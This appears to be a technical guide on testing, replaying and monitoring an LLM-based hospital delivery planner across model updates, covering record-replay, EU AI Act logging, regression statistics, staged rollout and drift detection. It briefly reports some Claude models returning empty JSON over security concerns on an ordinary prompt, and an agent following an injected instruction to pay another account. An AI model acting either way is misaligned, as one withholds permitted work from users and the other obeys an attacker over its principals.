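Storage should rarely be a problem. A planner that runs every half hour produces 17,520 records a year. If each record takes 200 KB, they take up about 3.5 GB in total.

Privacy is a bigger concern. Chawla and Koul (2026) warn in *Chronicle* that a recording can include secrets and personal data from prompts and tool inputs, and their system removes these before it saves anything. However, an edited prompt is no longer the text the model received. The hospital can avoid this problem by leaving patients' names out of the prompt, since the planner needs only ward numbers and items.

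### Replaying a run without the model

Sending a saved prompt to the provider again shows how the planner behaves today, with whatever model the provider now serves. To test how its own software handles the original reply, the hospital can replay the saved reply instead of calling the model. This still works after the provider has retired the model.

Chronicle, a system by Chawla and Koul, records an agent at its boundaries, the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route through the program. At each boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the run is identical to the original and makes no model calls.

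Full replay cannot test a repair to a tool, because the tool never runs. Chronicle's main feature, cut-point replay, lets developers choose which boundaries run live with new code while the others return saved outputs. For the lost insulin, the engineers would proceed as follows:

1. They save the run of 3 December, including the reply that names ward 7.
2. They mark the validator as a boundary and write a new rule that rejects any destination that does not match the order.
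3. They replay the run with the saved model reply and the live validator.
4. They require the test to pass only if the validator rejects the plan.

The test fails with the old validator and passes with the new one. The engineers can run it at no API cost whenever they change the code, and it will fail if someone accidentally removes the rule.

Chawla and Koul tested the method on six recorded failures. In each, a tool without a safety check carried out a harmful action, and a repaired version had a guard against that action.

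| Recorded failure | What went wrong | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The agent took the order number for the amount | Maximum refund |
| Invoice | The agent sent the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Share trade | The agent read a sum of money as a number of shares | Maximum trade value |
| Email | The audience was too broad | List of allowed recipients |
| Payout | An injected instruction substituted another account | Account check |
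| Deletion | The agent removed a file from a live system | Block on deletion |

In the share trade, the customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the unguarded tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The cut-point tests failed on all six unguarded tools and passed on all six repaired ones. A comparison method that replayed every boundary failed on the repaired tools too, because it always returned the recorded harmful result.

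The researchers also made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded harmful action through. Of the 141 they missed, 110 had no effect on the recorded input, and 31 altered details such as a status label but still blocked the action. Each recording tests only one input. A test based on the insulin order for ward 4 could pass even if the new rule failed for ward 2, so the hospital would need recordings of several different orders.

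Full replay reproduced every run identically in 20 repetitions. The benchmark used simulated models with fixed behaviour and never called a live provider, so this result shows that the replay software works, but not that Chronicle can capture everything a real API returns. Chawla and Koul also timed 50 calls with recording and 50 without on a small model running on a laptop, and found that recording added no detectable delay.

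The six failures are also simple. Each consists of a model call, a tool call and another model call, without loops or retries. Several of Chronicle's limits would matter at the hospital:

- Chronicle does not record tool calls that run in parallel, and the hospital has several robots moving at once.
- A tool that reads a clock or a stock database may behave differently in a replay, because Chronicle saves only the inputs and outputs at the boundary.
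- A live tool in a replay takes real actions, so the engineers must connect it to simulated robots.
- Chronicle notices if the new code calls a boundary more or fewer times than the original, but not if it makes the same calls in a different order.

Replay suits a planner that writes its whole plan at once, because the model's only reply comes before the code under test runs. It is less useful for a planner that chooses one action at a time. If a repaired tool blocks step 3, the saved reply for step 4 still assumes that step 3 succeeded. Engineers then have to stop the replay or let a live model continue, and if the provider has retired the original model, the live one will be different.

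### Making published planning results repeatable

Researchers who publish results from a hosted model face the same problem, since readers may not be able to call the same version. Chattopadhayay and Halder described a good protocol for this but followed only part of it. Their Belief-State Engine calculates the probability of each possible hidden situation and gives the model these probabilities instead of the full history. One test used a standard game with a tiger behind one of two doors. The player loses one point for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gains ten points, and opening the other loses 100.

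| Practice | What it protects against | What Chattopadhayay and Halder did |
|---|---|---|
| Give each method the same set of games | One method getting easier games | Used 40 shared games per test instead of the planned 300 |
| Run the methods under comparison on the same day | A provider's change affecting only one method | Listed this among their precautions |
| Call a fixed model version | A change in the middle of the study | Planned to where available, but gave the model as `gpt-4o`, without a date, in the results |
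| Repeat each game with three sampling seeds | Mistaking a lucky answer for typical behaviour | Used one seed |
| Repeat the study on an open-weight model | Results that nobody can check after a retirement | Did not run it, although the abstract claims a replication |
| Publish code, prompts and logs | Hidden differences in the set-up | Released them with the paper |

The full protocol would have taken about 100,000 API calls, which was beyond the study's budget. The results section has a clear explanation of this, but someone who read only the abstract would believe that an open-weight model had confirmed the finding.

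Chattopadhayay and Halder's results show why repeated runs matter. In the main comparison, the Belief-State Engine won 38 of 40 games (95%), while the two other methods each won 32 (80%). In a separate set of 25 games with the same prompt and temperature, the engine won 21 (84%). The results differed even on games that appeared in both sets, which they attribute to variation in GPT-4o. The 11-point difference between the engine's two win rates is about three-quarters as large as its 15-point lead over the other methods. With so few games, chance could account for much of either difference.

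Running both methods on the same day reduces the risk from a provider's change but does not remove it, because the provider can switch models partway through the day. Alternating between the methods call by call is safer, because any switch then affects both. Chawla and Koul did this when they measured how much delay recording adds, pairing calls with and without recording in random order.

Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) give a simpler example of good practice in *Seeking Specifications*, a study of models that write formal descriptions of programs. They named the model as `deepseek-reasoner` version 2025-01-20. The date matters because DeepSeek reuses its undated names. They generated three answers for each program and prompt, and when they moved from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1, they reran all their experiments instead of mixing results from two models. DeepSeek also published R1's weights,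 so other researchers can still run the model, though they cannot recreate the original servers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but as of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

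- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

*Article 12*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

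An operator could hardly identify a modification caused by a new hosted model without recording which model answered, although Article 12 does not mention prompts or model versions. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, presents a similar list as if it applied to every high-risk system. It also notes that Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep its logs for at least six months.

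The hospital's delivery planner is probably not high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Under the 2026 amendment, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems meant only for automation or efficient service do not qualify. A planner that only schedules deliveries would not qualify, but one that the hospital relied on to keep robots from hitting patients might. A system that ranked emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk under Annex III.

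If the planner were high-risk, the hospital would probably have most of the duties, because the Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. The hospital would be the provider even though it rents the model from another company.

High-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Moving to a new model might count as such a change, so the hospital should get legal advice before relying on this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

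Technical standards could eventually specify more exactly what to log. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions does not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for checking what. Regulators may not accept this reading of the law, but it still points to a gap in the run record above. If a pharmacist approves urgent plans, the record should include the pharmacist's name, the time, the version of the plan on the screen and any changes the pharmacist made. Without these details, an auditor could not tell whether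 the pharmacist had checked the trip to ward 7 or had never seen it.

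## Testing plans before accepting a new version

A regression suite is a fixed set of planning tasks with automatic checks. Engineers run it on the old version to get a baseline, and again whenever the model, prompt, tools or harness changes. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without such tests often find problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others.

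### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with an accepted outcome. (CI, or continuous integration, means running automatic tests on every change to a program.) That is enough to reveal a broken parser or a tool that the model no longer calls, but too few to measure a small loss of reliability. Suppose the hospital builds a suite of 200 tasks:

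| Source | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 140 | Linen, meals and routine medicines, drawn at random from each ward and each part of the day |
| Past failures | 40 | The insulin order for ward 4 that sent R2 to ward 7 |
| Rare, high-cost cases | 20 | An urgent blood delivery while the lift is out of order |

The run records supply the first two groups. Replaying a recorded failure tests only the hospital's own software, so the suite sends the same situation to the live model instead. The records may not contain any of the rare cases, so nurses and pharmacists should help write those.

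*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) also recommends rerunning a frozen suite of core workflows and past failures after any model change. The hospital can add tasks later, but it should compare versions only on tasks that both have attempted. It should also set some tasks aside while engineers adjust the prompt for a new version. If they tune the prompt until every test passes, the score will overstate how well the planner handles new orders.

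The suite has a higher share of difficult cases than the hospital's daily work, so its pass rate is useful for comparing versions but not for predicting how many of next month's deliveries will succeed.

### Scoring a plan

The test for the lost insulin might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "insulin-ward4-night",
  "origin": "failure of 2026-12-03",
  "critical": true,
  "situation": "situations/2026-12-03-0300.json",
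  "runs": 5,
  "checks": {
    "all_steps_executable": true,
    "delivered": [{"item": "insulin", "units": 10,
                   "to": "ward_4", "within_minutes": 30}],
    "forbidden": ["robot_in_childrens_ward_at_night"],
    "max_steps": 30,
    "max_reply_seconds": 120,
    "max_cost_usd": 0.40
  }
}
```

The file stores the situation (stock, orders and robot positions) instead of the finished prompt, so engineers can test a new version with the prompt they have written for it. The validator then simulates the new version's plan and checks that each step is possible, the insulin reaches ward 4 in time and no robot breaks a rule.

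Cost, delay and plan length need their own limits because a plan can reach its goal and still be worse. Comparing their averages between versions also helps. If the typical plan grows from 20 steps to 28, every plan may stay under a limit of 30 while the robots do much more work.

None of the checks compares a plan's text with that of an earlier plan, because requiring identical text would reject many good plans, including new ones from the old model. For example, R3 may be just as able as R2 to carry the insulin, and the order of two linen deliveries rarely matters.

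Some teams use another language model to judge the results. This is risky when comparing versions, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested four such judges on software repairs. Showing a judge the agent's final message made it accept more faulty repairs, and the size of the effect varied between agents. At the hospital, a new model that ends each plan with a confident summary could score better without planning any better. The summary would not affect a program that tracks where the insulin goes.

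Before accepting a new version, someone who knows the wards should also read a few dozen of its successful plans, looking for behaviour that no check covers.

### Comparing two versions on 200 tasks

Suppose the engineers run each task once on each version. The old version passes 180 tasks and the new one passes 176.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 166 | 14 | 180 |
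| Old version fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The 176 tasks with the same result on both versions carry no information about which is better. The comparison depends on the other 24, of which 14 newly fail and 10 newly pass. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10:

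*p* = 2 × [C(24,14) + C(24,15) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.54

C(24,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 tasks out of 24, and the factor of 2 accounts for uneven splits in favor of either version. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time, so the test gives no good evidence that the new version is worse overall. With 24 changed tasks, the split would have to reach 18 to 6 before *p* fell below the usual 5% threshold.

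*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided form of this test, which detects only a decline. In this example, it halves the *p*-value to 0.27, but the conclusion stays the same.

A high *p*-value does not show that the versions are equally good. The measured rate fell by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 7 points to a gain of about 3. With these results, the hospital could still be losing one delivery in 15 because of the change.

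The new version failed 14 tasks that used to work. The engineers should read all 14 failed plans, whatever the *p*-value is, because one of them could be the insulin order for ward 4, and ten improved linen rounds would not make up for that failure.

### Why each task needs several runs

Some of the 14 failures may be due to chance. If 160 tasks always succeeded on both versions and the other 40 succeeded half the time on both, one run per task would give an average of 180 passes for each version. On average, ten tasks would newly fail and ten would newly pass, even though no task's success rate had changed.

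To tell whether a task has regressed or was already unreliable, the engineers can run all 14 tasks ten more times on each version and count only the new runs. A task that succeeds ten times out of ten on the old version and three times on the new one has almost certainly regressed. If it succeeds about half the time on both, it was unreliable before the change.

A single run can also hide a regression. If an update lowers a task's success rate from 100% to 70%, one run will still pass 70% of the time, but five runs will all pass only 17% of the time. It is best to run every task several times from the start and to give critical tasks the most runs.

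Engineers should alternate test runs between the two versions instead of relying on old results, which may reflect a fault in the serving stack that the provider has since fixed.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Detecting a modest decline takes more tasks than many teams expect. Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new one on 85%, and the engineers test each version on a separate random sample. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The standard formula for the number of tasks per version is:

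*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The bracketed terms measure how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. A test for a decline only would need about 540 tasks. About 60 tasks per version are enough to detect a large fall, such as one from 90% to 70%.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the versions disagree on 12% of tasks, as in the example above, about 375 shared tasks would be enough to detect the same five-point fall.

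Repeated runs cannot replace more tasks. Running 68 tasks ten times each gives 680 results, but they cover only 68 situations. If the new version has trouble with two broken lifts at once and no task includes that situation, extra runs will not reveal the problem.

### Critical tasks need their own rule

The statistical test counts all failures equally. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) object to this kind of averaging because it hides the difference between minor and serious errors. Their framework subtracts ordinary costs, such as retries and staff time, from a system's benefits, but sets a separate maximum probability for each severe harm. It rules out any system that exceeds one of these limits, however well the system performs otherwise.

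The hospital can apply the same principle by accepting a new version only if it passes every run of every critical task, and only then comparing averages. With this rule, the hospital will sometimes reject a good version because of one unlucky run. It should also test the old version this way, because a critical task that already fails occasionally needs attention whichever model the hospital uses.

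Passing this test is limited evidence of safety. After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Running each of the 20 critical tasks 15 times would provide 300 runs, but the 1% limit would apply only to the average failure rate across the tasks, and one task could still fail much more often than the rest.

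The suite can therefore find dangerous failures more easily than it can rule them out. If the hospital can state a rule exactly, such as "the destination must match the order", the validator should also enforce it on every live plan.

### AgentAssay: statistical verdicts and cheaper tests

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) presents an open-source tool that runs an agent repeatedly on each scenario and calculates a confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive", an outcome most software tests don't have but one that is useful because a small sample often isn't enough to justify a pass or a fail.

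Suppose the hospital requires an 85% success rate and the planner succeeds in 90% of its test runs. The interval is about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and about 83% to 94% after 100. Both intervals include 85%, so neither result is conclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%.

When comparing versions, AgentAssay reports a regression only if the fall in the pass rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It reports a pass only if the test had enough runs to detect such a fall. If the smallest fall that matters is five points, the hospital's 180 and 176 passes would be inconclusive, because separate samples of 200 would detect a fall from 90% to 85% only about 45% of the time, even with a one-sided test.

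Checking many scenarios also creates false alarms. At a 5% threshold, 200 separate tests of an unchanged planner could produce up to ten false alarms on average. AgentAssay applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Its deployment gate then blocks a version that fails, releases one that passes with adequate test coverage, and sends everything else to a person.

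AgentAssay can also test the suite itself by deliberately damaging the agent. It removes an instruction from the prompt, takes away a tool or cuts the context short, then checks whether any tests fail. For example, the hospital could delete the rule about the children's ward. If the suite still passes, it has no working test of that rule.

Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for an agent that uses $5 to $15 per run. AgentAssay's simplest way to reduce this cost is to stop testing early. After each run, it updates a score that compares two possible success rates, such as 90% and 80%, and it stops when the score reaches a preset limit.

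With a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, the calculation works as follows:

1. Each success changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12.
2. Each failure changes it by ln(0.2/0.1), or about +0.69.
3. At −2.25 or below, testing stops and the version passes.
4. At +2.89 or above, testing stops and the version fails.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. On average, the test needs about 54 runs when the true success rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test.

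AgentAssay also condenses each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as the mix of tools, the number of steps and the cost. A statistical test then checks whether the overall pattern has shifted. The test could alert the hospital to a new model that sends pharmacists twice as many orders to confirm, even if every delivery succeeds.

Other methods adjust the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies, start from earlier results, use a cheaper model for some runs, or analyse saved runs. A cheaper model is a doubtful choice for testing an update, because it may not have the new version's regressions.

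**The experiments.** Bhardwaj tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The 7,605 runs cost $227. The main comparison used four of the models:

| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost per check | Behavioural changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Early stopping | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
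| Early stopping and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with an adjusted number of runs | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, using saved runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

These results are limited evidence because every agent passed every run. Early stopping therefore always ended testing after 22 runs, and the 78% saving would probably be smaller for a planner that sometimes fails. Pass-or-fail tests detected no drop in success because there was none.

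Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions either, and says that experiments that do so are still in preparation. The 86% figure therefore does not show whether the fingerprints would catch a harmful change, or how often they would flag a harmless one. Elsewhere, the paper gives 79% for fingerprints and 98% for the full system.

The zero cost comes from reusing saved runs, which cannot test a version that has never run. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and notes that saved runs of the old version can still serve as the baseline. The test agents were also much simpler than the hospital's planner, producing about 100 to 560 tokens per run on average, and none controlled robots. The three verdicts and early stopping use well-established statistics and are worth adopting. Fingerprints are better for choosing which plans a person should read than for deciding whether to accept a version.

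### Why the suite cannot be cut to the risky tasks

Testing would take less work if engineers could predict which tasks an update will break. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu looked for a way to do this. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also studied the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case. Their six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

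Across the five main updates, the new version failed between 2.6% and 55.2% of the tasks the old version had solved. The highest share came from a Mistral update tested on a set of hard mathematics problems. The new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved, even though its overall accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher.

The researchers tested these signals:

| Signal | What it measures |
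|---|---|
| Confidence | How probable a model considers its own answer |
| Margin | The gap between its two highest-scoring options |
| Attention entropy | How widely its attention spreads over the input |
| Output divergence | How far the two versions' probabilities for the answer options differ |
| Likelihood drift | How much more probable one version finds a given answer than the other does |
| Token divergence | How far their probabilities for each next token differ |
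| Representation drift | How far their internal numbers for the same text differ |

Each signal's score is how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen regression than to a randomly chosen task that still worked. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The new version's confidence did best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger test. On one set of programming tasks it scored only 0.42 for the Gemma update, which is worse than guessing. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped more often with programming and hard mathematics, but not for every update. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

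These scores cover only tasks that the old version had solved. The engineers know which tasks it solved in a test suite, but they don't know whether it would have solved a new order from a ward. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the range fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old model in three cases:

| Update and benchmark | Regressions caught using confidence | Regressions caught by comparing versions |
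|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, short programs | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming problems | 0% | 29.4% |

Running a random tenth of the tests would catch about 10% of the regressions. Running only the riskiest tenth would have missed at least 60% in each case, even with the better signal. The researchers knew which signal was better only after seeing the results. The programming tests contained few regressions, so the percentages for those tests are uncertain.

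Hosted models make prediction harder because closed APIs don't expose the attention weights and internal numbers that several signals need. Most signals also require running the new version on each task. For written answers, the only signal available beforehand was the old version's confidence, which scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on the programming problems in the last row of the table. Once the new version has run, the hospital has already paid for the plan and checking it with a validator costs almost nothing, so the hospital should run the whole suite.

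### Turning test results into a decision

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes deciding before testing what counts as unacceptable. A "production contract" states measurable requirements, and the test suite groups tasks by the kind of risk they represent. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with its own threshold, so gains in one group cannot hide losses in another. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every JSON reply correctly and produce no security violations.

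A contract for the hospital might read:

| Risk category | Requirement for a new version |
|---|---|
| Format | The parser can read every reply |
| Critical deliveries | Every run succeeds |
| Safety rules | No plan breaks one |
| Routine deliveries | No significant decline, and a person has reviewed every new failure |
| Cost and delay | Average cost rises by at most 20%, and 95% of plans arrive within two minutes |

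Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times. The database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks with structured JSON output varied more. The models differed in several ways that could each stop a parser. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that processed lists of items, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. When one prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns.

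The trial was small, and the researchers generated the responses by hand through Claude's web interface, which hides exact version identifiers and gives no control over the model's settings. They compared small models with large ones as well as successive versions, so some differences come from the choice of model rather than an update.

In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest a silent infrastructure change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain the difference equally well. They call their study exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition. The study supports testing each risk separately, but not any particular threshold.

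The gate works only if nobody can bypass it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a system for banks in which an agent cannot run unless a central inventory lists it as validated. When an agent passes validation, the system records the time, the test suite's version and a hash of the system prompt. If the provider's API reports a new model version, the system can change the agent's status automatically. The hospital could apply the same rule to its list of approved models.

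### Moving to the new version in stages

A version that passes the suite still has to handle orders nobody thought to test. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, delay and cost before switching traffic. The hospital can go further with a shadow run, in which both versions receive every live request but the robots follow only the old version's plans.

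At 48 plans a day, two weeks of shadow running give 672 pairs of plans, which is enough to detect quite small differences. API fees roughly double during the trial. The software must block the new version's tool calls, because a shadow plan that reserves a cold box would interfere with the real one.

A planner that chooses one action at a time causes the same problem here as in a replay. Once the two versions choose different actions, the hospital would need a simulator to give the new version the results of its actions.

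Next, the new version can control a small share of real deliveries, such as a tenth of the plans, or about 67 over two weeks. The hospital might start on weekday mornings, when staff can watch the robots, and add nights later. It should use one version for a whole shift, because alternating every half hour would mix up the effects of the two versions on the same robots.

The engineers should write down the rules for stopping the trial before it begins. Otherwise they may explain away an early failure, or stop as soon as the results look good. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If the engineers apply an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

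| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A medicine reaches the wrong ward or the wrong person | Return to the old version at once |
| A robot breaks a safety rule | Return to the old version at once |
| The validator rejects seven of the 67 plans | Return to the old version and investigate |
| All 67 plans finish without any of these events | Increase the share |

The limit of seven rejections assumes that the validator normally rejects 4% of plans. An equally good new version would reach the limit about 2% of the time, while one with a 12% rejection rate would reach it about 71% of the time. Smaller increases in the rejection rate would probably go unnoticed at this stage. Even if 67 plans contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 4%, so the new version's share should grow gradually.

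A job that begins under the old version should finish under it. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of a fraud detector. A tool rates a transaction 8 out of 10, which is highly suspicious. Before the model reads the result, engineers install a new version of the tool that uses a scale of 0 to 100. The model then interprets the 8 on the new scale, treats the transaction as nearly clean and lets it through, and the software reports no error.

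The same could happen if the hospital changed a stock tool from counting boxes to counting single doses. Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend keeping each release as an unchangeable package of code, prompts, tool definitions and model settings, and resuming every unfinished job with the package it started with. They write for Restate, a company that sells software for this purpose, but their advice is sound even without Restate's product.

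A hospital plan lasts about half an hour, so letting it finish on the old version delays the switch only briefly. This is harder for jobs that wait weeks for approval, because the provider may retire the old model before they finish. If the old version has a serious fault, such as sending medicines to the wrong wards, staff should stop the robots safely and make a new plan instead of waiting.

Returning to the old package needs its own tests. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements with one prompt, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. In the hospital's example, returning to the old version would restore 14 tasks but lose the 10 that only the new one handles. Staff may already rely on those 10, so the engineers should know which they are before switching back.

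### Keeping the suite outside the provider

The hospital will need its test suite most when it is leaving a model, and perhaps the provider as well. A suite stored on the provider's service may not be available then. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Evals, its hosted evaluation tool, on 30 November. It made existing tests read-only on 31 October.

The recommended replacement is Promptfoo, an open-source program. According to OpenAI's migration guide, customers can run it on their own computers and store the test definitions in a file alongside their own code. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced it was acquiring the company behind Promptfoo. Promptfoo has promised to maintain the open-source program and keep supporting models from many providers.

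That arrangement is safer than a hosted tool because a customer can keep running its copy if the company changes its plans. But one of the providers whose models are being compared still controls the test software. The hospital should keep the situations, checks and saved results as ordinary files in its own version control, in a format that another test program could read.

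## Detecting unannounced changes in a running service

A regression suite tests only the model in service on the day of the test. The hospital's planner then runs 48 times a day for months, and during that time the provider can change the serving stack, or even the weights, without telling anyone. To notice such a change, the hospital has to keep collecting answers and comparing them with earlier ones.

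A hosted model can answer the same request in several ways, so comparing single answers doesn't show whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead applies a standard statistical test to groups of answers. Let *P* be the probabilities of all possible answers to a fixed set of prompts in an earlier period, and *Q* the probabilities in a later one. The auditor collects answers from both periods and tests whether *P* = *Q*. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a given change.

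A positive result means the answers changed, not necessarily for the worse. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, the statistical distance between two services explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

An unchanged average score can hide regressions. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified seven of 12 mathematics tasks correctly before a known update and seven after it, but the two sets of seven differed. The hospital therefore needs one measurement to detect changes and another to assess the quality of plans task by task.

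### Logprob tracking

The cheapest test for change compares the logprobs of possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe the procedure:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output.
2. Save the logprobs that the API returns for the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat this to collect the same number of responses in each period.
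4. If a token is missing from one response, fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, because the true value cannot be higher.
5. Average each token's logprob over each period.
6. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences.

With *n* tokens, and with *a* and *b* as a token's average logprobs in the two periods, the result is:

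*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) / *n*

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| First token | Average logprob, Monday | Average logprob, Tuesday | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| "The" | −1.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| "X" | −2.60 | −3.05 | 0.45 |

The differences add up to 0.90, so *S* is 0.30. For the token "It", the change corresponds to a fall in probability from about 67% to 58%.

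Logprobs also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because rounding on the server depends on its load. A permutation test shows whether 0.30 is unusually large. The auditor pools Monday's and Tuesday's responses, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates *S*, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing changed between the two days, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and many of the shuffled groups should differ by as much as the real ones. If only four of the 1,000 shuffles reach 0.30, the *p*-value is 0.004.

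One token can be enough to detect a change because most changes to a model, such as further training, alter weights throughout it. Even a prompt unrelated to the change then gets slightly different probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made these versions by training a model a little further, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method perfectly separated changed models from unchanged ones.

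| Method | What it compares | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | The text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two scores overlap widely, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra test, but it clearly costs less. It was also much better at detecting small changes, such as a single step of further training, although all three methods did poorly with LoRA, a lighter form of training that changes the weights much less.

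The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The benchmark used ten responses from each version, so collecting that many after a change takes ten hours.

### What a survey of 189 endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

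| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models. Published weights therefore gave customers little protection against such changes when another company ran the model.

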